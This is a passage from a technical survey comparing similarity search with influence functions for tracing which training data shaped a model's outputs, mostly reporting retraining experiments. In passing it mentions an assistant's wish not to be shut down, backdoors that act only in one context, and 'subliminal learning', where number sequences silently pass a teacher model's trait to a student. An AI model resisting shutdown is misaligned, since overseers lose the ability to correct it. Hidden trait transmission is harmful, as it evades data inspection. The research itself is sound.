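As with the LDS, noise in the order of irrelevant documents can hide agreement about the few that matter. Rank-biased overlap reduces this problem, but a random sample may not contain any document that strongly influenced the answer.

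Schoenegger and Roth also inspected 60 sets of nearest neighbours from the Olmo 3 models. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a stock instruction or an invented persona. Hidden states often matched the format of the response. For one mathematics problem with a step-by-step solution, the gradient method's neighbours also divided the problem into steps, but last-token RepSim's did not. The methods agreed most when examples with the same format also had the same purpose. For one refusal, gradients and RepSim shared four of their five nearest neighbours, and all the retrieved examples used almost the same refusal wording.

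### What pairwise accuracy adds

Schoenegger and Roth report that pairwise accuracy was high for the Hessian-weighted method and the plain gradient methods, although the rankings hardly correlated. They conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the full ranking, and suggest that this may explain why different families of methods often do about equally well in applications.

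The definitions of the two measures make this explanation doubtful. Kendall's $\tau$ is itself a count of pairs. If two methods order a share $c$ of all pairs the same way, and there are no ties, then $\tau=2c-1$. The regression has a single input and can learn a negative weight for it, so it can reverse method $a$'s ranking whenever that improves the prediction. Its accuracy for one query is therefore about

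$$\max(c,\,1-c)=\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.3 or −0.3, and 0.75 to about 0.5 or −0.5. If $\tau$ is 0.5 for half the queries and −0.5 for the other half, the average correlation is zero and the average accuracy is 0.75. High accuracy with little correlation suggests that one method tends to reverse the other's ranking for some queries. Such a method is a poor substitute unless the user knows when to reverse its ranking. The regression learned this separately for each query from the other method's scores.

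### Word matching and influence functions

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared the tops of much longer rankings. They used 100,000 documents, each cut to 300 tokens, from DCLM, a collection of web text. Six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 100 short prompts, such as "Renewable energy sources include". Each prompt and its completion formed one query.

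They compared influence with BM25, which measures similarity by matching words. They left out embeddings, which they expect to work better but take more compute. For influence, they used EK-FAC, the approximation of the inverse Hessian that Grosse and colleagues had applied to large models. Ranking the documents for one prompt on OLMo2-1B took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

The table shows how many of one method's top 100 documents appear near the top of the other method's ranking for OLMo2-1B. The last column gives the share expected if the rankings were unrelated.

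| Places searched in the other ranking | BM25's top 100 found by influence | Influence's top 100 found by BM25 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 28% | 1% |
| 20,000 | about 80% | about 65% | 20% |

The two methods share only 11 of their top 100 documents, but that is about 110 times as many as chance would produce. This overlap is compatible with the low correlations that Schoenegger and Roth found, because two rankings can overlap at the top and be almost unrelated further down.

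Agreement varied greatly between queries. The top three documents from BM25 and the influence function matched closely for the prompt on renewable energy but had nothing in common for "If you look closely, you will notice". For a prompt about opening a locked door, BM25's third-ranked document was an irrelevant one about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, which the influence function ranked 9,772nd.

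The second and third rows show that documents sharing many words with the query tend to get fairly high influence scores, but many documents with high influence scores share few words with it. The other models showed the same asymmetry, though Gemma3-1B lost it beyond about rank 5,000. This asymmetry may arise partly because the scores were not normalized, which favours documents with large gradients.

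Two design choices affect what the overlap means. Anders and colleagues ranked documents by the absolute value of their influence, so a document that made the completion less likely could rank as high as one that made it more likely. In the dog and ibuprofen example, the two methods would agree if both ranked the forum post first, even though its influence is negative. The researchers also used the same documents for all six models, but the developers of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 have not published their training data. For those models, the scores estimate the effect training on a document would have, whether or not the model ever trained on it.

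### The dispute over prefiltering

Anders and colleagues propose combining the two methods by retrieving candidates with BM25 and ranking them with an influence function. Schoenegger and Roth advise that any substitute used to save compute, including for prefiltering, come from the same family as the method it stands in for. Neither team retrained a model to test its advice.

To test their proposal, Anders and colleagues took the top 100 documents from one method, added 100 random documents, and measured how well the other method's scores separated the two groups. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a document drawn from the top 100 scores higher than one drawn from the random 100. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores separated BM25's top documents from random ones with an area of 0.83, but BM25 scores separated the influence function's top documents with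 an area of only 0.63.

The higher figure shows only that documents BM25 retrieves tend to have more influence than random documents. Anders and colleagues interpret it as support for retrieving with BM25 and refining with influence, but a prefilter also has to retain the most influential documents. The evidence on retention is the 0.63 and the table's lower figures, 28% and 65%. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that BM25 may miss a considerable portion of the most influential documents.

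The ranking step cannot recover a document that the prefilter has removed. If BM25 keeps 1,000 of the 100,000 documents, the influence function needs only a hundredth of the gradients, but on average 72 of the 100 documents it would have ranked highest are lost. Lower-ranked documents take their places, so the final list still has 100 entries and gives no sign of the loss. Keeping 20,000 documents retains about 65 of the top 100 but reduces the search's computation by at most a factor of five.

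A word-based prefilter such as BM25 could remove the veterinary note because it lacks the query's key words. If BM25 removed the note and kept the forum post, the influence function could correctly give the post a negative score and still fail to identify the source of the warning.

Some of the missing documents may not matter. If they rank high only because their gradients have large norms, removing them with a prefilter may even make the list more useful. Someone who wants a few influential examples, rather than all of them, can also accept a low retention rate.

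Rankings based on hidden-state similarity also miss many of the most influential examples. *FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) used Euclidean distance between final-layer states to choose candidates for an influence function. For a BERT classifier trained on more than 390,000 sentence pairs, the nearest 50,000 examples, about 13% of the training set, contained close to 60% of the most influential ones. The nearest 5,000 contained about 20%. The paper's 80-fold reduction in computing time comes from combining several improvements with a prefilter that keeps only 1,000 examples, so it retains even fewer of the most influential ones.

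### The cost of staying within one family

Schoenegger and Roth's advice has a practical drawback. A plain gradient product might be a better prefilter for an influence function than BM25, but it needs a gradient for every training document. Grosse and colleagues found that computing these gradients, rather than the inverse Hessian, was the main obstacle for large models. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. A gradient-based prefilter saves little unless its gradients take much less compute, for example because they cover only the last layer.

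Grosse and colleagues first used a word-based prefilter to select 10,000 sequences per query. They warn that this step "significantly biases the results". If two queries have different influential sequences, the difference may come from the prefilter rather than the model. The prefilter also hides cases where the model generalizes between texts that share an abstract theme but few words.

Their alternative was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries at the same time. The queries' gradients are too large to keep in memory, so the researchers compressed them, with little effect on the scores. With $N$ documents and $Q$ queries, this takes $N$ training gradients. A prefilter that passes on a fraction $f$ of the documents takes up to $fQN$, because each query has its own candidates. If the candidate sets don't overlap, prefiltering is cheaper only when

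$$fQ<1$$

The break-even point is 100 queries at $f=1\%$ and five at $f=20\%$. Prefiltering therefore makes most sense for explaining a few answers, and shared gradients for studying many.

A researcher who uses a prefilter can estimate how much it misses by computing influence for a random sample of the rejected documents. The sample has to be large. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the 72 missing documents are among 99,000 rejected ones, so a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about seven.

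### Agreement with an estimate of influence

All the influence rankings in these comparisons are estimates. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the usual ways of making the Hessian invertible move the influence estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it should approximate. When a similarity score disagrees with an influence function, either or both could therefore be wrong.

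Agreement with an estimate limits the possible agreement with true influence only loosely. Let $a$ be the correlation between similarity and the estimate, and $b$ the correlation between the estimate and true influence. The correlation $c$ between similarity and true influence must satisfy

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\;c\;\le\;ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.45$, $c$ could be anywhere from −0.84 to 0.93. Even if similarity agreed with the estimate at $a=0.9$, $c$ could be as low as 0.02.

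Anders and colleagues found that BM25, which matches words, shared 11% of its top 100 with EK-FAC but only 1% with a plain gradient product. If EK-FAC is closer to true influence, word matching may agree with true influence more than cruder estimates suggest. They call EK-FAC the better estimator because it approximates the Hessian more closely, but they did not check it against retrained models.

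Gradient-based methods can also differ in which examples they identify well. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) tested gradient similarity and influence functions on a reward model, which learns to predict which of two summaries people prefer. Removing the 30% of examples that gradient similarity rated most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing those the influence function rated most helpful reduced it only to about 56%. The influence function was better at identifying harmful examples. Removing the 10% it ranked worst raised accuracy by up to 1.5%, whereas removing those gradient similarity ranked worst did about as well as removing examples at random. Prefiltering with gradient similarity could therefore lose harmful examples that an influence function would have found.

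Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the sentences that caused a model to learn something. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. If only the first model learned the property, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property. So when a similarity search and an influence function return different documents, the search may have found sentences with the property that the influence function ranked lower.

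## Similar text without influence, and influential text that is not similar

A training example can closely resemble a query without affecting the model's answer, and an example with little resemblance to the query can have a large effect. Similarity retrieves examples with the wrong effect when near-identical inputs have opposite labels, or when a backdoor works in only one context. Similarity and influence also differ because of redundant data, indirect evidence, or properties of the data that no reader could see. The evidence for these differences varies in strength. Some researchers removed data and retrained, some trained a model on the data in question, and others relied on influence functions, whose errors can be mistaken for a real difference between similarity and influence.

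### Many copies of the same information

Redundancy can make a highly similar example almost irrelevant. Suppose the training set consists of $n$ identical examples with input 1 and label 1, and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 fits a single weight. For a query with input 1, the model's output is

$$w=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With one copy, the output is 0.5, and removing that copy lowers it to 0. With 100 copies, the output is 0.9901. Removing one copy lowers it to 0.9900, while removing all 100 lowers it to 0. The 100 leave-one-out effects add up to 0.0099, a hundredth of the effect of removing all the copies together.

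An influence function has the same limitation. It estimates the effect of one copy almost exactly, because the training signal shrinks as the copies accumulate. The model's output differs from the label by 0.5 with one copy and by only 0.0099 with 100. But adding up the estimates for all 100 copies gives about 0.01, so the sum is almost useless for predicting the effect of removing them all.

Hidden states are no better than an external encoder at telling duplicates apart, since both give identical texts identical vectors. But searching with either can reveal that a text has many near-copies. A researcher could then treat the text and its near-copies as a single source and retrain the model without any of them.

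### The nearest image in a larger training set

Real datasets contain many examples that overlap without being copies. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) studied this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Retraining a generator for every training image would take too much compute, so they trained ensembles whose members they could switch off.

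Each training image goes to a different combination of members. With four members, for example, each of six images can go to a different pair. To remove the image that members 1 and 2 trained on, one switches both off and regenerates the picture from the same starting noise. Members 3 and 4 never trained on that image, but between them they trained on all the others. Most of the ensembles had 22 members, each trained on about half the data, which allows 705,432 combinations.

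For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford found the most similar training image and compared the effect of removing it with that of removing each of the others. In sets of a few hundred images, removing the most similar one tended to change the picture more than removing most others. As the sets grew, its effect looked increasingly like that of a random image. An ensemble trained on 8,192 handwritten digits generated digits that closely matched training images, yet removing those images made no visible difference.

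In another experiment, Dai and Gifford divided about 60,000 black-and-white digits into 190 groups and removed one group at a time. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, no removal changed a single pixel. They call such pictures unattributable because the ensemble could have produced them with any one group removed.

The method removes an image's influence exactly, but it is not the same as retraining. Switching off half the ensemble also changes the weight of the remaining images and removes anything peculiar to those members. When a single image has little influence, these side effects could determine the ranking and make it look random.

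Dai and Gifford trained one model on a set of 384 images and 384 more models, each with a different image left out. They compared the eight training images most similar to a generated picture with the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 283 of 1,024 pictures, compared with about 159 expected by chance. When they used ablation instead of retraining, the count was 272. Retraining therefore confirms that similarity and influence were only weakly linked even in a small set, but the evidence for larger sets comes only from ablation.

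Redundancy is a likely cause, since the largest effect of removing any single source shrank as the training sets grew. Dai and Gifford did not remove combinations of sources, so the similar images may still be influential as a group. If no single image is highly influential, a better similarity measure could not find one, even if it used the generator's hidden states.

### The same phrases in the opposite order

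A text can also share nearly all the query's words yet have almost no estimated influence because the words come in the wrong order. Grosse and colleagues found that training sequences had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. If a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", then "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" should have little influence, although a word search or a text encoder would rank it near the top.

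This finding comes from an influence estimate, but training experiments also support it. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". A model's hidden states might differ between the two orders, but averaging those states over a whole sentence would probably blur the difference.

### Removing the texts that state a fact

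The best-known case of influential texts that do not match the query comes from a 2023 experiment by TRAK's developers. They used the fact-tracing data of Akyürek and colleagues, which labels the Wikipedia sentences that state each fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts the model had learned from them. Then they removed training examples for all 50 facts at once and fine-tuned the model again eight times for each set of removals.

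Removing all 10,780 examples labelled as stating the facts lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. Removing about 18,000 examples chosen by BM25 lowered it by 10 points, while removing a similar number chosen by TRAK lowered it by 34.

TRAK's developers suggested several explanations. A model could learn which country has the largest pyramid by combining "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt", though neither sentence alone contains the answer. It could also learn that a person from Korea is Korean from a sentence about a person from Bulgaria being Bulgarian. Some labels may also be wrong because, as Akyürek and colleagues note, the annotation was only partly manual.

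However, the experiment measured each fall from 100%, because the original model knew all 50 facts, and a retrained model can lose facts even when no data has been removed. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with their own 50 facts and found that models retrained on the full dataset answered only 86% correctly on average. The falls of 10 and 12 points in the 2023 experiment may therefore have come largely from new random seeds.

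Yu and colleagues measured falls from this retrained baseline and removed 11,522 examples with every method. They also tried a different loss for the gradients. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the usual loss is $-\log p$ and the alternative, the negative log-odds, is $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

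When a model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of the token's log-odds. The published version of TRAK includes a similar factor, which Yu and colleagues dropped for the comparison.

| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall on other facts with the same relations (points) |
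|---|---|---|---|
| All examples that state the facts | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, usual loss | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 27% | 15.3 |
| Gradient dot product, usual loss | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 22 | 17% | 8.4 |

The published version of TRAK did no better here than removing the labelled examples, perhaps because Yu and colleagues used one trained model instead of ten. When TRAK used log-odds, removing the examples it chose and retraining the model lowered accuracy by 40 points, even though three quarters of the fact-stating examples remained. This is strong evidence that much of what the model needed was in other texts.

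Removing those texts also damaged the model's knowledge of other facts with the same relation (last column), such as other capitals if the fact concerned a capital. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the removed examples taught the kind of answer a relation calls for. Such examples might be close to the query in the model's hidden states, because they require similar predictions. Neither experiment removed hidden-state neighbours, so this remains untested.

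### How much of the gap is error in the estimate

The retraining results suggest that influential texts seem unrelated to the query partly because the influence estimates are poor, but that estimation error does not account for most of the gap between influence and similarity. Switching to log-odds made all three methods select more of the examples that state the facts, and removing the selected examples did more damage. The original scores had therefore missed some similar texts that mattered. Even with the better scores, however, the methods left out at least 73% of the fact-stating examples.

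In another experiment, estimation error accounted for nearly all of the apparent mismatch between similarity and influence. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on documents about 50 invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. The functions have new names, so the model could have learned their values only from these documents. BM25 found every relevant document, but the gradient dot product found only 7% of them on average, which would wrongly suggest that most were similar to the query but had no influence.

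The gradient dot product also found every relevant document when it used log-odds in place of the usual loss and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens rather than all of them. With the usual loss, the tokens that state a function's value contributed almost nothing to the score, because the model had learned to predict them confidently. Averaging over the whole document diluted that small contribution further.

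The repair worked less well when the documents taught rules for sorting objects into queues. It raised the share of relevant documents that EK-FAC found from 19% to only 55%.

Redundancy made the original estimates worse. As the number of documents per function rose from one to 50, the share of them that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. A low score for each of the 50 documents may be correct if the score is meant to estimate the effect of removing only that document, but all 50 should still rank above documents about other functions.

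An inaccurate estimate of influence can also make similarity look like a better substitute for influence than it is. Dai and Gifford tested a fast approximation of their ablation method, which uses derivatives instead of switching off members. The approximation's eight top-ranked images overlapped with the eight most similar ones for 838 of 1,024 pictures, compared with 272 for the exact calculation.

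### Hidden states and the form of a question

The invented functions also directly test whether a model's hidden states reveal where it learned something. Yu and colleagues phrased their questions in a form, such as "The output of f(67) is", that appears in none of the documents that teach the functions. RepSim, using the last token's state in the final layer, found only about 10% of the relevant documents, compared with 2% expected by chance.

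They then added short distractors with the same form as the question but about an irrelevant function. RepSim found none of the relevant documents and ranked essentially every distractor for a question above the documents the model had learned the answer from. BM25 still found 96% of the relevant documents because it could match the function's unusual name. On the sorting rules, which had no distractors, RepSim found 14% of the relevant documents and BM25 found all of them.

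The causal link in this experiment was certain, and the hidden states came from the model that had learned the facts, but their similarity still depended on the form of the text. However, the test covered only one layer and one token position, and a state taken where the function's value appears might have matched the question better.

### Indirect evidence for grammar and facts

A model has more ways to learn a pattern from real language than from an invented function. In the filtering experiments described earlier, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They applied influence functions only to test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

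For grammar, retraining usually confirmed that the removed sentences mattered. One test concerned words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore"). Retraining the largest model without sentences that use such words properly reduced its accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

The influence functions found the removed sentences more often for some patterns than for others. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the target property, compared with at most 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". Many of the other sentences contained related evidence. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but links "boy" with a masculine pronoun.

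Facts were harder to remove. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its training text, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 right. For each of these, the researchers deleted every sentence they could find that named both of the fact's entities, such as Paris and France, as well as sentences naming only one of them if that entity was fairly rare. The filtered model failed on only 261 of these facts, so it still got about 60% right. These correct answers may have come from sentences the filter missed, from related facts, or from a general tendency to give certain answers. Each condition had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the losses.

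Among the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences for each fact the model did lose, only 19% on average named both entities, while 66% named just one. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of these fragments to their normalization, which divides by the length of the gradient and so gives more weight to a single name in a very short text. The scoring method therefore accounts for part of the apparent mismatch between the facts and their most influential sentences.

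Retraining established the influence of the deleted sentences as a group, but not of the partial matches, because the researchers did not retrain without those. They compared influence functions with BM25 but not with hidden states. Hidden states might link the two sentences about the boy if the model represents "himself" and "his" similarly, but they could just as easily match sentences about injuries.

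### Themes, languages and procedures

As with the assistant's wish not to be shut down, Grosse and colleagues found a shift from shared phrases to shared themes in a conversation where someone asks an AI assistant to trade a little harmlessness for more helpfulness. The assistant refuses and warns of "a race to the bottom". For the 810-million-parameter model, a highly influential text used the same phrase in a discussion of parody and misinformation. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was about designing goals for AI agents that would not lead them to cause damage.

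Larger models also showed more influence between texts in different languages. These results suggest that word overlap becomes a worse guide to influence as models grow, but embedding similarity may not, since a multilingual encoder, for example, places translations near one another. For such queries, influence may correspond more closely to similarity of meaning in larger models.

The evidence is only an estimate, which Grosse and colleagues did not test by retraining. The largest model in their check of EK-FAC's accuracy had 810 million parameters. They also set aside sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant to the query. Nobody knows whether those sequences reflected errors or real influence, and leaving them out makes influential sequences look more closely related to the query than they do in the full ranking.

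The estimated effects were also small. Adding another copy of the text about AI agents would raise the probability of the assistant's whole answer by about 13%. Such answers apparently depend on a great many texts, so a single influential example only partly explains an answer, even when its theme matches closely.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of estimate on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the mathematical questions, influential documents often showed how to solve such problems, in worked examples or in code, but rarely contained the answer. Documents that were influential for one problem tended to be influential for others of the same type with different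 numbers.

An external encoder could match a question about a slope to a tutorial on slopes because both have the same subject. Matching the question to a program that calculates a slope without using the word "slope" would be harder. If the model takes similar steps for the program and the question, its hidden states for the two might be similar, but an influence estimate cannot show whether they are.

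### Number sequences that pass on a trait

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Subliminal Learning*, where training text influenced a model's behaviour without visibly resembling it. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl in more than 60% of its answers, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such increase.

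Here the researchers established influence by training a model on the data and comparing it with a control. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers cannot simply encode "owl" in a way that any model could decode.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start from parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher move a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $\Delta_T$ as it acquires the trait. The student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to imitate the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input, with squared error as the loss. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, the student's step is approximately

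$$\Delta_S=\eta\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The dot product cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student against the teacher's change. If the teacher acquired the trait through its own gradient step, the student's step also makes the trait more likely, to a first approximation, unless the dot product is zero. The result requires both models to have the same $J$, and different base models have different $J$.

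An external encoder cannot use $J$ and would probably give almost the same scores to numbers from either teacher. RepSim uses hidden states from the right model, the student, but it would still leave out the difference between the teacher's and student's outputs, which is the training signal in this calculation. A gradient score includes that signal, though it might be too weak to detect in a single sequence.

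Cloud and colleagues did not test RepSim, but in one experiment they put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and the model did not acquire the preference. Processing the numbers in a forward pass was therefore not enough to produce it. The hidden states could still contain a trace of the preference, but a similarity search would have to separate that trace from everything else that number sequences have in common.

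## Embeddings trained or adjusted to predict influence

Vector search doesn't require the vectors to represent meaning, so if a network produced vectors whose dot products matched counterfactual influence, an ordinary index would find influential examples as quickly as it now finds similar ones. Researchers have tried to approximate this by training the encoder on measured or estimated influence, adding gradients to hidden states, and searching for a concept instead of a single query.

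### Training an encoder on fine-tuning results

Sun and colleagues built their method, AirRep, by training the small text encoder GTE-Small further on the results of real fine-tuning runs:

1. Draw 100,000 examples as a training pool and 10,000 others as targets, then sample 100 subsets of 1,000 examples from the pool.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each subset.
3. Record each copy's loss on every target, and standardise the losses for each target across the 100 copies.
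4. Train the encoder to give a subset a higher score for a target if fine-tuning on that subset led to a lower loss.

They repeated the first three steps 100 times, which produced 10,000 fine-tuned models. Let $r_i$ be the standardised loss after training on subset $i$, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, and let $f_i$ be the encoder's score for that subset. The training objective for one target is

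$$L=-\sum_{i,j:\,r_i>r_j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma(f_i-f_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The objective falls as the better subset's score rises above the other's. The weight $w_{ij}$ is zero if the two results differ by less than 0.1, since such a small difference may be due to chance. Otherwise it equals the difference, up to a maximum of 5.

This gives the encoder information that ordinary contrastive training lacks. In the dog and ibuprofen example, models trained on subsets with the forum post should have a higher loss on the warning than models trained on subsets with the veterinary note. The encoder can then learn to score the note above the post, although both are about dogs and painkillers. But the encoder's only input is text, so it can learn only distinctions that recur across many examples.

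Instead of adding up the scores of a group, AirRep takes a weighted average of the individual scores $s_i=\mathrm{Enc}(q)\cdot\mathrm{Enc}(z_i)$, with more weight on examples whose scores are far from zero:

$$f(q,S)=\sum_i\alpha_i s_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|s_i|}{\sum_j\exp|s_j|}$$

Suppose a group of ten documents contains the veterinary note, with a score of 3, and nine irrelevant texts with scores of 0. The plain average is 0.3, but AirRep gives the note 69% of the weight, so the group's score is 2.07. Replacing one irrelevant text with a second copy of the note doubles the plain average to 0.6 but raises AirRep's score only to 2.50. The formula therefore reduces the noise from irrelevant examples and gives less credit to later copies. Because the weights depend on the absolute values of the scores, a very harmful example also gets a large weight.

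### How well AirRep predicts retraining

Sun and colleagues tested AirRep with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), using Qwen2.5-0.5B models fine-tuned on 100 new random subsets of each of four datasets. FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu contain instructions and responses, and SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe answers. LoGra is an influence function that uses compressed gradients.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
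|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, mean over tokens | 896 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.039 |
| GTE-Small, without further training | 384 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| TF-IDF word matching | – | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 | 0.100 |
| LESS | 8,192 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.256 | 0.162 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.262 |

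The further training raised GTE-Small's average from 0.077 to 0.262 without making its vectors longer. AirRep's lead over LoGra comes mostly from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. The two are nearly tied on Tulu.

Much of that lead also depends on the weighted average. When Sun and colleagues trained the encoder with a plain average instead, it scored 0.198, barely above LoGra. The weighting doesn't change the score of a single example, so AirRep's advantage may be much smaller when it ranks documents one by one. The same weighting helped LoGra and the original GTE-Small only marginally. Each gradient method also used a single checkpoint, although LESS and TRAK normally average over several.

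The encoder's training data and the LDS both come from small models fine-tuned on random subsets, so the LDS measures almost exactly what the encoder learned to predict. AirRep still outperformed LoGra on subsets larger than those it was trained on. Neither result shows how well AirRep finds the few documents responsible for a particular answer.

### Transfer to other models and the cost of training

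An encoder trained on results from Qwen2.5-0.5B also worked for larger models. For Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion parameters, its LDS on FLAN was comparable to that of the best gradient methods. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat LoGra even when LoGra used the Llama model's own gradients. Different models therefore seem to learn similar things from the same fine-tuning text.

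Like any separate encoder, AirRep gives every model the same scores, so explaining a difference between two models would require training an encoder for each. Sun and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method would work for pretraining data.

AirRep transferred less evenly between kinds of data. On FLAN, the share of queries whose top-ranked example came from the same task rose from 51% with GTE-Small to 86% with AirRep. On SafeRLHF, the share whose top-ranked example had the same safety label fell from 91% to 87%. Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to the lack of harmful content in UltraChat, the collection of conversations used to train the encoder. An encoder trained to predict influence in one kind of data can therefore become worse at making distinctions that matter in another.

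Producing the fine-tuning results for AirRep took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, and training the encoder took about five more, for a total of 200 GPU-hours. A version that needed less compute, trained on about 100,000 examples, performed about as well as LoGra with 1,152 numbers per example. Including training, this version uses less compute than LoGra when scoring more than about 475,000 examples. In 24 GPU-hours, it could process over 100 million examples, and LoGra about two million. At that speed, LoGra could process roughly 17 million examples in 200 GPU-hours, so the full version of AirRep saves compute only on collections larger than that, or when its users apply the same encoder to several collections.

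### Copying the rankings of a slower method

An encoder can also learn from another attribution method instead of from retrained models. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, took this approach for image generators. Their slow method starts with a generated picture $q$ and changes the generator's parameters in one step that makes it worse at producing $q$. It then measures how much worse the generator has become at reconstructing each training image $z$:

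$$\tau(q,z)=L(z,\theta_{-q})-L(z,\theta_0),\qquad \theta_{-q}=\theta_0+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla L(q,\theta_0)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, $N$ is the number of training images, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian. For a small step, the difference in loss is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_0)^{\top}F^{-1}\nabla L(q,\theta_0)$$

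so the slow method is close to an influence function. It takes more than two hours per query with about 100,000 training images.

To speed up a slow attribution method, Wang and colleagues combined image features from DINO, a self-supervised encoder, with text features from CLIP and passed them through a small trainable network. They generated 5,000 images, found the 10,000 training images nearest to each one in DINO's feature space, and ranked those training images with the slow method. They then trained the network to produce vectors whose cosine similarities predict these ranks.

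Choosing candidates by similarity saves compute but affects what the network can learn. For a tenth of the network's training cases, Wang and colleagues drew a random image from outside the candidates and labelled it as least influential. This slightly improved agreement with the slow method, but it also teaches the network to rank images that don't resemble the picture last, even if they are influential. The trained vectors can therefore correct the order of similar images but are unlikely to find influential ones that look different.

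Wang and colleagues tested each method on 110 generated pictures. For each picture, they removed the training images that the method ranked highest, retrained a generator from scratch, and measured how much its loss on the picture increased. The increases are in thousandths. D-TRAK is a gradient method for image generators.

| Method | Time per query | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
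|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| DINO and CLIP text, untrained | 19 milliseconds | 4.88 | 5.55 | 8.02 |
| DINO and CLIP text, trained | 19 milliseconds | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 5.44 | 6.60 | 9.59 |
| Slow method | 2.3 hours | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 |

The untrained features had about 60% of the slow method's advantage over random removal, and training closed roughly half of the remaining gap. The effect on the generated pictures was less clear than the effect on the loss. When models retrained without 1,000 images generated the pictures again, the average pixel difference was the same for trained and untrained features.

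How well tuned embeddings predict influence depends heavily on the data used to tune them. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), tuned DINO and CLIP features to retrieve the example images from which a generator had learned a particular object or style. In the retraining test of Wang and colleagues, the tuned DINO features scored 4.75 with 500 images removed, compared with 4.76 for the original features, so the tuning had not made them better at predicting the effect of removal.

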